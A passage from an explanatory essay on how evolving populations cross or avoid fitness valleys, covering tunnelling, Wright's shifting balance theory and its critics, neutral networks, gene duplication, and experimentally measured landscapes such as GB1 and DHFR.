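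Influenza A has been cited as a possible case, because a 2007 study found that several changes to its surface protein hemagglutinin had occurred together. But nobody knows what fraction of pairs of mutations is beneficial, and many pairs share a first mutation. If that first mutation is neutral, having M possible partners instead of one raises its chance of success by a factor of only about √M.

### Population size and the first peak reached

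Population size also affects which peak a population reaches first. Servajean and Bitbol studied populations with weak mutation that start from a random genotype and measured the fitness of the first peak they reach. This measure excludes any later escape from that peak, but drift still affects the result because it allows some downhill steps on the way there.

In a population of one, every mutation fixes, so the population wanders at random until it comes to a peak. In a very large population, every step leads uphill, and the outcome depends on which peaks are easiest to reach by uphill paths. If a low peak is easier to reach than a high one, a very large population can do worse than a population of one. A population of intermediate size mostly climbs, but an occasional harmful mutation can take it away from the slopes of a low peak before it reaches the top.

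Servajean and Bitbol found this effect in some landscapes but not in others. They generated NK landscapes with three loci, each interacting with one other. Averaged over all these landscapes, larger populations reached higher first peaks. But among the landscapes with more than one peak, the height of the first peak rose steadily with population size in only about 40 per cent. In about 30 per cent, it was greatest at a finite population size. In several other models with sparse peaks, even the average height over landscapes was often greatest at a finite size.

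This advantage applies only to early adaptation. Given unlimited time, larger populations always have higher average fitness in their model, although a very large population may take an extremely long time to find the highest peak when mutations are rare.

### Evidence from digital organisms

To tell whether harmful mutations helped a living population adapt, researchers would have to track every mutation and its effects, which is hard. They can do this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) used digital organisms to find out what happens when harmful mutations cannot occur.

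In one treatment, the software replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. Control populations, which evolved with harmful mutations allowed, reached significantly higher fitness in the long run. This suggests that harmful mutations can sometimes help evolution.

The researchers then traced the ancestry of the most successful genotype in each control population and undid each harmful mutation along it to see what would have happened. In a blog post about the work, Covert reports that 50 populations evolved for 45,000 generations each and produced only 36 harmful mutations that a later mutation turned into a clear advantage. These valley crossings were rare, and further evolution depended on only 11 of them, but without those 11 it stalled, possibly for a very long time. Covert's explanation matches tunnelling: a harmful mutant persists for a few generations, long enough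 for a descendant to acquire the second mutation.

Covert and colleagues report that, in other treatments, populations without neutral mutations partly made up for this with pairs of harmful and compensating mutations. A much higher or much lower mutation rate reduced or removed the long-term benefit of harmful mutations. Because the researchers controlled whether harmful mutations occurred, the comparison is strong evidence that these mutations can improve adaptation. The frequency of valley crossings is harder to apply to living things because it depends on which computations the programs' designers chose to reward.

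*From Bad to Good* reports a higher frequency in simulated asexual populations of 1,000 RNA genomes, in which fitness depended on how closely a molecule's folded shape matched a target. Nearly a third of the mutations in the line leading to the final population's common ancestor were harmful when they arose. More than half of these later became neutral or beneficial through a compensating mutation, which appeared well before the harmful one had fixed. The two then spread together, as in tunnelling. However, many of the compensating mutations may only have repaired damage, so crossings to higher peaks may have been less common.

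In sexual populations, recombination can bring the two mutations together from different individuals, but it can also break up the beneficial combination. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) analysed this trade-off for two loci in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*. They found that recombination speeds up crossing until its rate roughly equals the benefit of the double mutant, and slows crossing at higher rates. In Covert and colleagues' experiments, harmful mutations remained useful even with recombination.

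## Does dividing a population help it cross valleys?

Sewall Wright's shifting balance theory relies on the fact that small populations cross valleys by drift more easily than large ones. Wright pictured a species as many small, partly isolated subpopulations, or demes. Drift would occasionally carry one deme across a valley, and migration would then spread its new combination of genes to the rest.

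Theory and experiments support the idea that drift can carry a small population across a valley. Dividing a species can also make it cross sooner, but only if the demes are small enough and the migration rate stays within a limited range. There is little evidence for Wright's broader claim that most adaptation arises this way.

### Wright's three phases

*A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) describes the theory's three phases. In phase I, drift takes a deme down into a valley and towards a new peak. In phase II, selection takes it up that peak. In phase III, the new combination of genes spreads through the species. If each deme has N individuals and a fraction m of them are immigrants, each deme receives Nm immigrants per generation.

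Phase I needs small demes. In 1941 Wright calculated that the chance of a shift between peaks in a sexual population is roughly proportional to

(W₀/W₁)^(2N)

Here W₁ is the population's mean fitness at the old peak, and W₀ is its mean fitness at the lowest point of the best route to the new one. For a valley 5 per cent deep, this factor is about 1 in 30,000 when N is 100, and about 5 in 10²³ when N is 500. *Can Evolution Cross Adaptive Valleys?* (Rogers, 2015) gives average waiting times of about a million generations for a population of 100 and 10²³ generations for one of 500, which is far longer than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

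Migration also has to be low in phase I, because immigrants bring back the old genes. A common criterion is no more than about one immigrant per deme per generation. In phase II, selection for the new combination has to outweigh both drift and immigration, so the deme can't be too small and the migration rate m has to be lower than the strength of selection.

Phase III needs more migration. One way a new combination can spread is if the boundary between the two types moves steadily into the less fit type's territory. According to Coyne and colleagues, this cannot happen in a species made up of separate demes if m is lower than s, the strength of selection against intermediates. Nm must therefore exceed Ns. If phase I limits Nm to about 1, Ns must be below 1, so demes of 100 could complete the process only for valleys shallower than about 1 per cent.

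The other way is a chain reaction, in which a few migrants from the successful deme trigger a peak shift in a neighbouring deme, which then sends out migrants too. This can work even if demes receive less than one immigrant per generation. The odds favour shifts towards the fitter peak by (W₂/W₁)^(2N), where W₁ and W₂ are the mean fitnesses at the lower and higher peaks. If the higher peak is 1 per cent fitter, the odds are about 7 to 1 in demes of 100 and 21,000 to 1 in demes of 500. But in demes of 500 almost no shifts happen in either direction unless the valley is very shallow. With too many migrants, the fitter combination can't become established in any deme because immigration swamps it while it is rare. The chain reaction therefore works best when Ns and Nm are both intermediate.

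Wright expected fitter demes to grow and send out more migrants. Coyne and colleagues argue that this would add very little. A combination with an advantage of s already spreads at a rate roughly proportional to s, and the extra migration adds only about s², which is 0.25 per cent when s is 5 per cent.

### When subdivision shortens the wait

Bitbol and Schwab (2013) used a simpler model to show more exactly when subdivision helps. In *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, they studied an asexual species divided into D identical demes, with migrants equally likely to move between any two. Demes never die out, and fitter ones neither grow nor send out more migrants. The species must cross a two-mutation valley or plateau.

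At best, a species divided into D demes crosses the valley as quickly as its fastest deme, which on average takes about 1/D as long as a typical deme. Subdivision can therefore help only if an isolated deme takes less than D times as long as the undivided population.

Dividing a population doesn't speed up valley crossing if the demes are large enough to cross by tunnelling. The rate of tunnelling is proportional to the number of individuals, so twenty demes of 500 produce successful double mutants no faster than one population of 10,000. Division speeds up crossing substantially only if each deme is small enough to fix the first mutation by drift, though the undivided population may be large enough to tunnel.

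In the earlier two-mutation example, an undivided population of 1,000 would take about 250 million generations to cross the valley. If we divide it into 20 demes of 50, the harmful mutation fixes in one of them about once every 1.4 million generations. The second mutation then takes about 74,000 generations to arise and fix in that deme. Until then, each immigrant with the original genotype has about a one in ten chance of taking over the deme and undoing the first step.

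If each deme receives more than about one immigrant every 7,000 generations, it will probably lose the first mutation before the second one fixes. If it receives fewer than about one every 40,000 generations, the double mutant takes longer to spread to the other 19 demes than it took to arise. With one immigrant every 15,000 generations, the whole species crosses the valley in roughly 2.7 million generations, about 90 times faster than the undivided population.

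Bitbol and Schwab derived general conditions for such a window of migration rates and confirmed them with simulations. They also found large gains outside it. In the example, the divided population would still cross about 20 times faster with one immigrant per deme every thousand generations, but one every generation would remove the advantage. Wright's version should work with more migration, because he assumed that the necessary variants were already present in the species, so a deme in the valley would not have to wait for a new mutation.

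The benefit of dividing a population also depends on the valley's depth. When the undivided population would cross by tunnelling, the greatest possible benefit comes when the first mutation lowers fitness by about 1.6/N, or 3 per cent for demes of 50. The undivided population crosses a much shallower valley more easily, while in a much deeper one even the demes rarely fix the first mutation.

### Experiments with viruses and bacteria

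Rogers describes a 1999 experiment in which Burch and Chao forced a virus that infects bacteria into a valley. They repeatedly started new colonies from a single virus, which made drift overwhelm selection. Fitness fell so suddenly around generation 22 that a single harmful mutation was probably the cause. They then started each colony from more viruses, and selection outweighed drift again.

With a modest number of founders, fitness recovered in several steps. Reversing one harmful mutation would have taken only one step, so Rogers concludes that new mutations had taken the virus to a different peak. This is good evidence that phases I and II can happen, but the recovery does not show that the new peak was higher than the old one. The experiment also relied on repeated bottlenecks of one individual, which Rogers notes may not happen in nature.

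In *A tortoise–hare pattern seen in adapting structured and unstructured populations*, Nahum, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested whether restricting migration leads to better adaptation. They first simulated evolution on smooth and rugged NK landscapes. On smooth landscapes, populations with restricted migration adapted more slowly than those with unrestricted migration but reached the same final fitness. On rugged landscapes, they also started more slowly but eventually reached a higher fitness.

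The researchers then let *E. coli* evolve in sets of subpopulations, with migration more restricted in some sets than in others, and found the same pattern they had seen on rugged landscapes. The bacteria with more restricted migration gained fitness more slowly at first but ended up fitter. They also accumulated more mutations, which suggested that the higher peaks were farther away. Nahum and colleagues treat the overtaking as a sign of ruggedness, because on a landscape with a single peak the slower population should catch up but not overtake.

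This is evidence that subdivision can help on a rugged landscape, but it doesn't show that any subpopulation crossed a valley. When migration is unrestricted, the first lineage to gain a large advantage can replace all the others, including some on slopes that lead to higher peaks. Restricting migration gives those lineages time to climb, which they can do without losing fitness.

Small populations seem to take more varied routes than large ones. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* reports on 24 small populations of *E. coli*, with about 500,000 cells each, and 6 large ones, with about 25 million each. After 500 generations, the small populations differed significantly from one another in fitness, both on glucose alone and in a broth with many nutrients. Migration could in principle spread the fittest bacteria to the other populations.

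However, being small is not generally an advantage. Servajean and Bitbol also calculated how population size affects the first peak reached on eight experimentally measured landscapes. Larger populations generally did better, although on two landscapes an intermediate size was clearly best. These calculations were for undivided populations. For divided ones, Bitbol and Schwab cite two experiments in which subdivision sped up adaptation and one in which it did not.

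### The case against Wright's general theory

Wright started from the idea that mass selection, meaning selection among the individuals of a large population, is slow. He thought this partly because helpful mutations are rare and partly because differences between individuals often come from their environment and not their genes. Coyne and colleagues reply that artificial mass selection has changed traits far faster than anyone has seen them change in nature. Larger populations should also respond faster to selection, and experiments have found that they do.

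Wright also thought that species often have to lose fitness to reach a higher peak. His critics accept that there are many peaks, but point out that a valley between two species today doesn't show that either crossed it. Suppose a population with genotype aabb splits in two. One half gains fitness by becoming AAbb and the other by becoming aaBB. If A and B work badly together, hybrids will be unfit and a valley will separate the two halves, even though both have only moved uphill.

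A species can sometimes change from one successful form to another even if intermediate individuals are unfit. Coyne and colleagues give the example of birds that eat either small or large seeds, so that medium-sized bills are inefficient. A population with a medium average bill size can still contain many birds with efficient small or large bills, so its average can shift towards large bills without a fall in mean fitness. Changes in the environment can also remove a valley for a time, so drift may not be necessary.

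Their main theoretical objection is to phase III. A mutation that is always helpful can spread past a geographic barrier through a few migrants, because it has an advantage even when rare. A combination that had to cross a valley is at a disadvantage while rare, so a sparsely populated area can stop it from spreading. Drift is also strongest in small populations at the edge of a species' range, but most migrants move from the crowded centre to the edge. And if different favourable combinations evolve in different demes, recombination may break up both when they meet.

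The critics then looked for cases in nature. In small populations of the Brazilian water plant *Eichhornia paniculata*, chance removes one of the three flower types, after which a self-fertilising type can take over. The critics consider this a fairly convincing example of drift displacing a population from its peak, but they found no evidence that the new type spreads to populations that still have all three flower types.

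A bacterium that infects the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* comes closer to the complete process. Mothers pass it to their offspring, and it spreads only once it has infected about 15 per cent of a local population. It probably passed that threshold by chance in a few places, and from there it spread through California in a wave. However, it lowered the flies' average fitness by about 2 per cent, so they did not become better adapted. Coyne and colleagues found no case in which all three phases had produced a fitter species.

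In 1991, Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight reported an experiment that seemed to support Wright. They kept flour beetles in separate groups and let the more productive groups send out more migrants. These groups became more productive than groups in which migration didn't depend on productivity. Coyne and colleagues object that almost any heritable trait would respond to such selection, with or without valleys. The experiment also had only one line for each selection schedule and did not test whether selecting individuals from one large population would have worked as well.

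### The reply and the rejoinder

Wade and Goodnight (1998), in *The Theories of Fisher and Wright in the Context of Metapopulations*, defended the theory. According to their opponents' summary in Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000), *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, they argued for each of its components separately. They said that most species are subdivided, that epistasis occurs, and that some studies find several fitness peaks. They also said that selection between groups happens in nature and changes populations in the laboratory, and that drift can turn the effects of interacting genes into variation that ordinary selection can use. They added that Wright wanted to explain the origin of new adaptations, whereas Fisher wanted to explain the refinement of existing ones.

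Coyne and colleagues replied that Wright's theory needs all of these components to work together in a particular order, so evidence for each one separately is much weaker than evidence for the whole process. They also argued that most of the cited examples of group selection involved interactions between relatives, and that the traits in those examples could spread without drift taking a population across a valley.

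One example was an experiment on hens, which Wade and Goodnight had cited as a case where group selection succeeded and individual selection failed. The experimenter bred from the most productive cages of sisters, and egg production rose as the birds became less aggressive. But the comparison hens had not been selected for anything, and they lived alone, where they couldn't attack each other. The selected hens only came close to matching them. The experiment shows that selecting families can reduce aggression, but not that it works better than selecting individuals.

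Coyne and colleagues answered the claim about Wright's aims by quoting his 1978 statement that the process was "the principal basis for evolution under exclusively biparental reproduction". In another reply to the critique, published in 1998, Peck and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that phase III might work more often than the critics allowed. Coyne and colleagues rejected that defence too in their rejoinder. Coyne later wrote in a blog post, *Teaching Evolution*, that the critique had persuaded Wright's colleague James Crow to give up the theory. Crow had earlier interpreted the beetle experiment as support for it.

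Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Coyne and colleagues treat mass selection as the default explanation and require evidence for all three phases of shifting balance before they accept it as an alternative. Plutynski notes in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate* that this side appeals explicitly to parsimony. The standard is hard to meet, because researchers can rarely tell whether a population lost fitness long ago, and the critics themselves say it is impossible to test how common shifting balance is. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the process never happens. But without such cases, Wright's claim that it explains most adaptation is unsupported, especially since populations may often have had routes to higher peaks that avoided the valleys.

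## Do neutral paths and extra dimensions let evolution avoid valleys?

A valley lies on a particular route between two genotypes, and a population can avoid it if another route exists. Some routes consist of mutations that don't change fitness. Others go around the valley through loci or alleles that a simpler picture of the landscape leaves out. Both kinds are more common when each genotype has more neighbours, and in some measured landscapes most populations could reach high peaks without losing fitness. But these routes help only if populations find them in the time they have.

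### Neutral networks

In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a word game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word. For example, WORD becomes GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. Maynard Smith argued that working proteins must form a connected network, because evolution by natural selection cannot pass through proteins that don't work. For such a network to exist, each working protein needs on average more than one neighbour (a protein that differs by one amino acid) that works at least as well. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so slightly more than one in 1,900 would be enough.

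A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. These networks can be large in RNA. Here the phenotype is the molecule's secondary structure, which is the pattern of pairs that its nucleotides form when the chain folds back on itself. Many mutations leave this pattern unchanged. A chain of 30 nucleotides has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences but only about 20 million possible structures, so a structure has on average some 50 billion sequences.

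Even a large population can move over a neutral network. If neutral mutations occur at rate µ per individual, a population of N produces Nµ of them in each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so they fix at rate µ whatever the population's size. As the population drifts, its fitness stays the same but the genotypes one mutation away change, and a single mutation may then produce a fitter phenotype that it could not have produced before.

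Srivastava and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much this helps. Suppose single mutations from a network lead to ε other phenotypes, and each phenotype has a random fitness. The network is a peak only if its own phenotype is the fittest of the ε + 1, which has probability 1/(ε + 1). A network with 99 neighbouring phenotypes therefore has a 1% chance of being a peak, even if each genotype on it can reach only a few of them.

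However, an RNA molecule's fitness depends on more than its structure. If the molecule also needs a particular sequence, for example to bind a protein, fewer mutations are neutral and the network is smaller.

### Holey landscapes

The evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets applied similar reasoning to whole genotypes. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (Østman and Adami, 2018) reports his argument that separate peaks disappear when the number of dimensions is very high, because neutral ridges connect them. He called such landscapes "holey" because unfit genotypes are holes in a nearly level surface of fit ones.

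In the simplest version of the argument, each genotype is viable with probability p, independently of the others. With L loci and *a* alleles per locus, a genotype has n = (*a* − 1)L neighbours. We can start from one viable genotype and explore its viable neighbours, then their viable neighbours, and so on. Each genotype we reach has n − 1 neighbours besides the one we came from, and on average (n − 1)p of these are viable. If this number is below 1, the exploration soon runs out of new genotypes. If it is above 1, the exploration can continue until it has covered a large share of all viable genotypes. The threshold is therefore

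p_c ≈ 1/(n − 1)

For 1,000 loci with two alleles each, a giant connected cluster of viable genotypes appears once slightly more than one genotype in a thousand is viable. Physicists call this sudden change percolation. The calculation ignores paths that meet again at the same genotype, but these make little difference when there are many loci. Even at twice this threshold, the giant cluster contains only about 80 per cent of viable genotypes, and about 14 per cent have no viable neighbour.

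The same calculation applies to a landscape with many levels of fitness. Suppose fitness is random and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Genotypes with a fitness above 0.998 then make up 0.2 per cent of the total. With 1,000 loci, this is twice the threshold, so most of them lie on one connected ridge. A population on this ridge could cross most of genotype space without its fitness varying by more than 0.2 per cent. But a difference of 0.2 per cent is effectively neutral only in populations well below 500. In a larger population, selection would act against many of the steps.

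Østman and Adami doubt that evolution relies on such ridges. They argue that neutral ridges may be a tiny fraction of the available paths, so a population may be more likely to cross a short, shallow valley than to follow a long ridge. They tested this with simulated populations of 100 individuals, which could reach a target genotype either by two mutations, through an intermediate with 30 per cent lower fitness, or by a longer path on which every mutation was neutral. Populations often crossed the valley unless the mutation rate was very low. This supports their point about short valleys, but the simulation had only one ridge, and Gavrilets's argument depends on a great many ridges.

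They also object that in a holey landscape the fittest genotypes must be spread throughout genotype space, whereas they found that high peaks cluster together in NK landscapes with 20 loci. They acknowledge that 20 loci are too few to meet Gavrilets's criterion for high dimension. As they increased the number of loci from 21 to 30, the number of peaks grew exponentially, and they saw no sign of ridges replacing peaks. This is weak evidence against ridges. Fitness contributions in the NK model are continuous random numbers, so exact ties almost never occur, and a nearly level ridge would still contain many points that count as peaks.

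### Extradimensional bypass and gene duplication

A population can also avoid a valley by climbing around it. The theorist Michael Conrad argued in 1990 that adding dimensions to a landscape can turn a peak into a saddle point, from which the population can climb along a new dimension. Such a route is called an extradimensional bypass. In the earlier three-locus example, the mutation C opened a bypass around the valley between ab and AB.

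More neighbours make such an exit more likely. Suppose each neighbour of a genotype independently has a one in a thousand chance of being fitter. A genotype with 10 neighbours is a peak 99 per cent of the time, but one with 9,000 neighbours is a peak only about once in 8,000 cases. However, the chance that a neighbour is fitter falls as the population gets fitter, so extra dimensions may only postpone the point at which no single mutation helps.

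Gene duplication adds dimensions to the genotype, because positions in the second copy of a gene can mutate independently of those in the first. Suppose mutations A and B in one gene are each harmful alone, and one working copy of the gene is enough. After a duplication, one copy can remain ab while the other acquires A and then B. An individual with one ab copy and one Ab copy is as fit as its ancestor, so the valley has become a plateau. In the earlier example of a population of 100,000, with the same advantage for the double mutant, this would shorten the average crossing from about 2.5 million generations to about 18,000.

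The duplicate has to survive long enough for this to happen. A second copy can be harmful if it makes too much of a protein, and mutations that disable a spare copy are far more common than a specific pair that improves it. Theorists have also paid little attention to this kind of route. Srivastava and colleagues point out that models usually assume a genotype space of fixed size, although duplications, insertions and deletions could change it fundamentally.

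### Peaks and paths on a random landscape

On a House of Cards landscape, adding loci makes peaks a smaller share of genotypes but increases their number. With *L* loci and *a* alleles per locus, a genotype is a peak with probability 1/((*a* − 1)*L* + 1), so the expected number of peaks is *a*^*L*/((*a* − 1)*L* + 1).

| Loci | Alleles per locus | Genotypes | Share that are peaks | Expected number of peaks |
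|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 93 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 | 49,932 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 31 | 33,825 |

The last two rows have the same number of genotypes, but each genotype in the last row has 30 neighbours instead of 20, so there are fewer peaks. Extra connections between existing genotypes remove peaks. New loci add connections too, but they also add genotypes, some of which are new peaks.

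The peaks that remain also rank higher. With ten two-allele loci, the average peak is fitter than about 92 per cent of genotypes, and with a thousand such loci it is fitter than 99.9 per cent. Whether this brings populations closer to the best possible fitness depends on how fitness is distributed. Srivastava and colleagues simulated adaptive walks on House-of-Cards landscapes with different numbers of alleles. With more alleles, the walks ended closer to the global peak's fitness when fitness values followed a uniform distribution, but farther from it when they followed a normal distribution.

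A large number of peaks doesn't mean that the best one is inaccessible. Let β be the difference in fitness between two genotypes, measured on a scale where fitness is evenly spread from 0 to 1. A path of ℓ mutations between them is accessible if the ℓ − 1 genotypes along the way all have fitness values between those of the two ends, in rising order. Krug and Oros give the probability of this as

β^(ℓ−1)/(ℓ − 1)!

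If the two genotypes differ at all L loci, there are L! direct paths, so the expected number of accessible ones is Lβ^(L−1). This approaches zero as loci are added, unless β is almost 1. Indirect paths, which reverse some mutations or use other alleles, are longer, so each is less likely to be accessible, but there are far more of them.

With two alleles, a locus that differs between the start and end of a path must mutate an odd number of times. It therefore contributes a factor of β + β³/3! + β⁵/5! + … = sinh β to the expected number of accessible paths. For L loci, the expected number is (sinh β)^L, apart from a factor proportional to L. This shrinks towards zero if sinh β is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1, so the threshold is β ≈ 0.881, where sinh β = 1. The calculation includes some paths that visit a genotype more than once, but Krug and Oros explain why these don't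 affect the threshold.

The threshold falls to 0.631 with three alleles and 0.509 with four. For a randomly chosen genotype that differs from the global peak at every locus, the chance of an accessible path to the peak is 1 minus the threshold, or about 12 per cent with two alleles, 37 per cent with three and 49 per cent with four. Their approximation for larger numbers of alleles gives about 84 per cent with twenty. Near the threshold, a typical accessible path has only about 1.25 mutations per locus with two alleles and 1.83 with four.

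These results assume that any allele can mutate directly to any other. If each allele can mutate only to the next or previous one in a series, as when a genome gains or loses one copy of a gene at a time, a large random landscape has no accessible path from the lowest copy number at every locus to the highest. The results also depend on how mutations interact. If an isolated pair of mutations blocks the path, as in the NK model, only another allele at one of those two loci could open one.

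### Detours around blocked paths in a protein

*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) shows how often such alleles exist in GB1, a section of a *Streptococcus* protein that binds to antibodies. The researchers varied four of GB1's 56 amino acids, which gave 20⁴, or 160,000, variants. They measured each variant's fitness as a combination of how reliably it folded and how well it bound to an antibody.

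The researchers first allowed only two amino acids at each site, as earlier experiments had done. They found 29 sets of 16 variants in which the mutant with all four changes was the only peak. Of the 24 direct paths from the original protein to each of these mutants, between 1 and 12 were accessible. They then took about 20,000 pairs of mutations with reciprocal sign epistasis, which blocks both direct paths, and searched the remaining variants for indirect paths.

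One way, which Wu and colleagues call a conversion bypass, uses a third amino acid at one of the two sites. In the earlier notation, a population at ab first changes a to a third variant, A′, then b to B, and finally A′ to A. Wu and colleagues found at least one such path for more than 40 per cent of the blocked pairs. The other way, a detour bypass, uses another site. The population acquires a mutation there, then A and B, and finally reverses the extra mutation. Fewer than 20 per cent of the blocked pairs had a detour bypass, but the experiment allowed only two other sites for each pair, and a whole protein has many more.

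These bypasses made the high peaks much easier to reach. The landscape had 30 peaks, 15 of them fitter than the original protein. Only 34 per cent of variants had accessible direct paths to all 15, but allowing indirect paths raised this to 93 per cent. Bypasses were also common in simulated adaptive walks. When every beneficial mutation was equally likely to fix, 59 per cent of steps swapped one amino acid for another without bringing the protein closer to the peak where the walk ended. This fell to 17 per cent when the most beneficial mutation always fixed.

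The experiment is strong evidence that restricting each site to two amino acids can make evolution look more constrained than it is. The exact figures are less certain, because Wu and colleagues had too few data for 6.6 per cent of the variants and estimated their fitness with a statistical model. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, left such variants out and counted 182 peaks instead of 30. Most of Wu and colleagues' analysis allowed any amino acid to replace any other, but a single change in DNA can produce only about 6 of the 19 alternatives at a site. When they added this restriction, fewer variants were accessible, though indirect paths still helped substantially. The four sites interact unusually strongly, so bypasses may be more common or less common at other sites.

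### Random fitness on realistic phenotypes

Simulations can cover much larger genotype spaces than experiments. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a set from 2022 that simulated RNA folding, protein folding and the self-assembly of tiles. The researchers gave each phenotype a random fitness, picked a starting phenotype and a target, and made the target the fittest of all. They searched for a path from the start to the target on which every mutation either raised fitness or left the phenotype unchanged. Random fitness makes this a hard test, because similar phenotypes are no more likely than others to have similar fitness.

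In most of the models, such a path existed for more than 60 per cent of the pairs. In two protein-folding models, it existed for at most slightly over 1 per cent. To find out why, the researchers swapped the phenotypes of randomly chosen genotypes, which broke up the neutral networks but left each phenotype with as many genotypes as before. In another protein-folding model, this cut the share of pairs with a path from 67 per cent to zero. Reducing the dimension, by allowing only some positions in the sequence to mutate, also lowered the share sharply. Neutral networks and high dimension therefore both helped to make such paths common.

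The researchers also tested natural RNA structures of 20 to 40 nucleotides. Almost every completed search found a path, although searches involving longer molecules ran out of computing time more often. Without neutral mutations, only 27 to 63 per cent of pairs had a path.

Evolving populations were less successful than these searches. In simulations with random fitness and several genotypes present at once, about 30 per cent of populations reached the target along an accessible path when the RNA had 20 nucleotides, and almost none did when it had 40. When fitness depended on similarity to the target, every population whose run finished reached it. The simulations are good evidence that valley-free paths can be common even when fitness is random, but populations may need similar phenotypes to have similar fitness in order to find them.

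### High peaks in an antibiotic-resistance gene

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured fitness in living bacteria, in a much larger experiment than the one on GB1. They varied nine nucleotides of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that bacteria need and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The nine nucleotides determine three amino acids and have 4⁹, or 262,144, combinations. The researchers grew bacteria with 99.7 per cent of these variants together in the presence of trimethoprim and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its frequency.

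About 93 per cent of the variants didn't work. Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants, which included nearly all the working ones and the non-working variants next to them. It had 514 peaks, 408 of them less fit than the original gene. But 74 peaks were much fitter, and bacteria with these variants were highly resistant to the antibiotic.

Adaptive walks reached the high peaks surprisingly often. Of a million simulated walks from random starting points, 76.5 per cent ended on one. The researchers also simulated 2,600 whole populations, in which several variants could compete, and 73.1 per cent reached a high peak within 100,000 generations. Half of these populations took fewer than about 5,000 generations.

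The high peaks also share most of their basins. A peak's basin is the set of genotypes with an accessible path to it. A typical high peak was accessible from 69 per cent of the landscape, while a typical low peak was accessible from 28 variants. The paper's summary describes the 74 high peaks as effectively sharing one basin of 104,496 variants, which is the number with access to more than one high peak (77 per cent of the landscape). All 74 were accessible from 47.5 per cent of variants. Which high peak a population reached therefore depended heavily on chance, and walks from the same starting point typically ended on about 30 different ones.

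Long detours explained little of this, unlike in GB1. The shortest accessible path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every mutation had led directly towards it. All the high peaks had one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme, and in 78 per cent of the walks that reached these peaks, the population acquired one of the two first. This early change greatly increased fitness and led populations to a region with many high peaks.

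Srivastava and colleagues cite the landscape of the bacterial gene regulator TetR as another that is both rugged and easy to navigate. But Li and Zhang found that the DHFR result doesn't hold in general. They simulated adaptive walks on six measured landscapes and calculated how often the walks ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks, the same share that Papkou and colleagues had counted as high. Between 32.4 and 96.9 per cent of walks did, depending on the landscape. In the House of Cards, the figure was about 25 per cent, so the least favourable real landscape was only slightly better than a random one.

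Li and Zhang also argue that the DHFR landscape is less rugged than Papkou and colleagues thought. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that a completely random landscape would have a similar number of peaks. Li and Zhang point out that this estimate assumed working variants have only working neighbours, but many also have non-working neighbours, which they easily exceed in fitness. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of the working variants, the landscape had 1,487 peaks on average, nearly three times the real number. Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with the same size and ruggedness generally gave at least as good a chance of reaching high peaks as the measured landscapes did.

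Papkou and colleagues had suggested that higher peaks having larger basins could explain their result, and higher peaks did have larger basins in all six landscapes. But this relationship was strongest in a fluorescent protein whose high peaks were the hardest to reach, so large basins cannot by themselves explain why evolution succeeds. Li and Zhang caution that complete measurements exist only for landscapes with few variable sites. With many more sites, peaks that now look inaccessible might become reachable, and finding a fitter genotype among many equally fit ones might be a greater problem than crossing valleys.

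### Accessible paths that populations miss

An accessible path matters only if populations are likely to take it. Srivastava and colleagues report that in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, adding alleles created more accessible paths to the global peak but lowered the share of accessible paths that ended there, because it opened even more paths to other peaks. They therefore propose judging a landscape by the average fitness of its peaks, weighted by the chance that a population reaches each one.

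Mutation also produces some phenotypes much more often than others. In simulated populations drifting over a neutral network of RNA sequences, common structures appeared orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. A common structure could take over the population even if a rarer, fitter one was also accessible. This may not matter much, because small differences in structure often have little effect on function.

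A neutral network can delay a population for a long time. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations with Biomorphs, computer-generated figures whose shapes develop from a few genes. After a million steps, about 32 per cent of adaptive walks were still moving across large neutral plateaus, and the rest had stopped on local peaks. A population can usually escape a plateau more easily than a peak because it can keep moving without losing fitness, but nothing directs it towards the exit.

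Uphill paths can also be too long for a population to climb in practice. In 2019, the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis where a population that always takes the steepest step still needs an enormous number of steps to reach the peak. On one with only 120 loci, a population that fixed one mutation every second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang.

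Such a landscape also always has a short path to the peak. The loci at which the population's genotype differs from the peak form a smaller landscape. Without reciprocal sign epistasis, this smaller landscape can have only one peak, so some mutation towards the peak must raise fitness. The same is true after each such step, so every genotype has an accessible direct path to the peak. The population misses this path because the steepest step is often a different one, and the population can reverse the same mutations many times on the way up.

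Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from these constructions. Nobody knows whether real landscapes have this form. The model also leaves out much of how populations evolve, including drift and tunnelling, whose effect on such long climbs is unknown.

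## Does high dimension rid loss surfaces of bad local minima?

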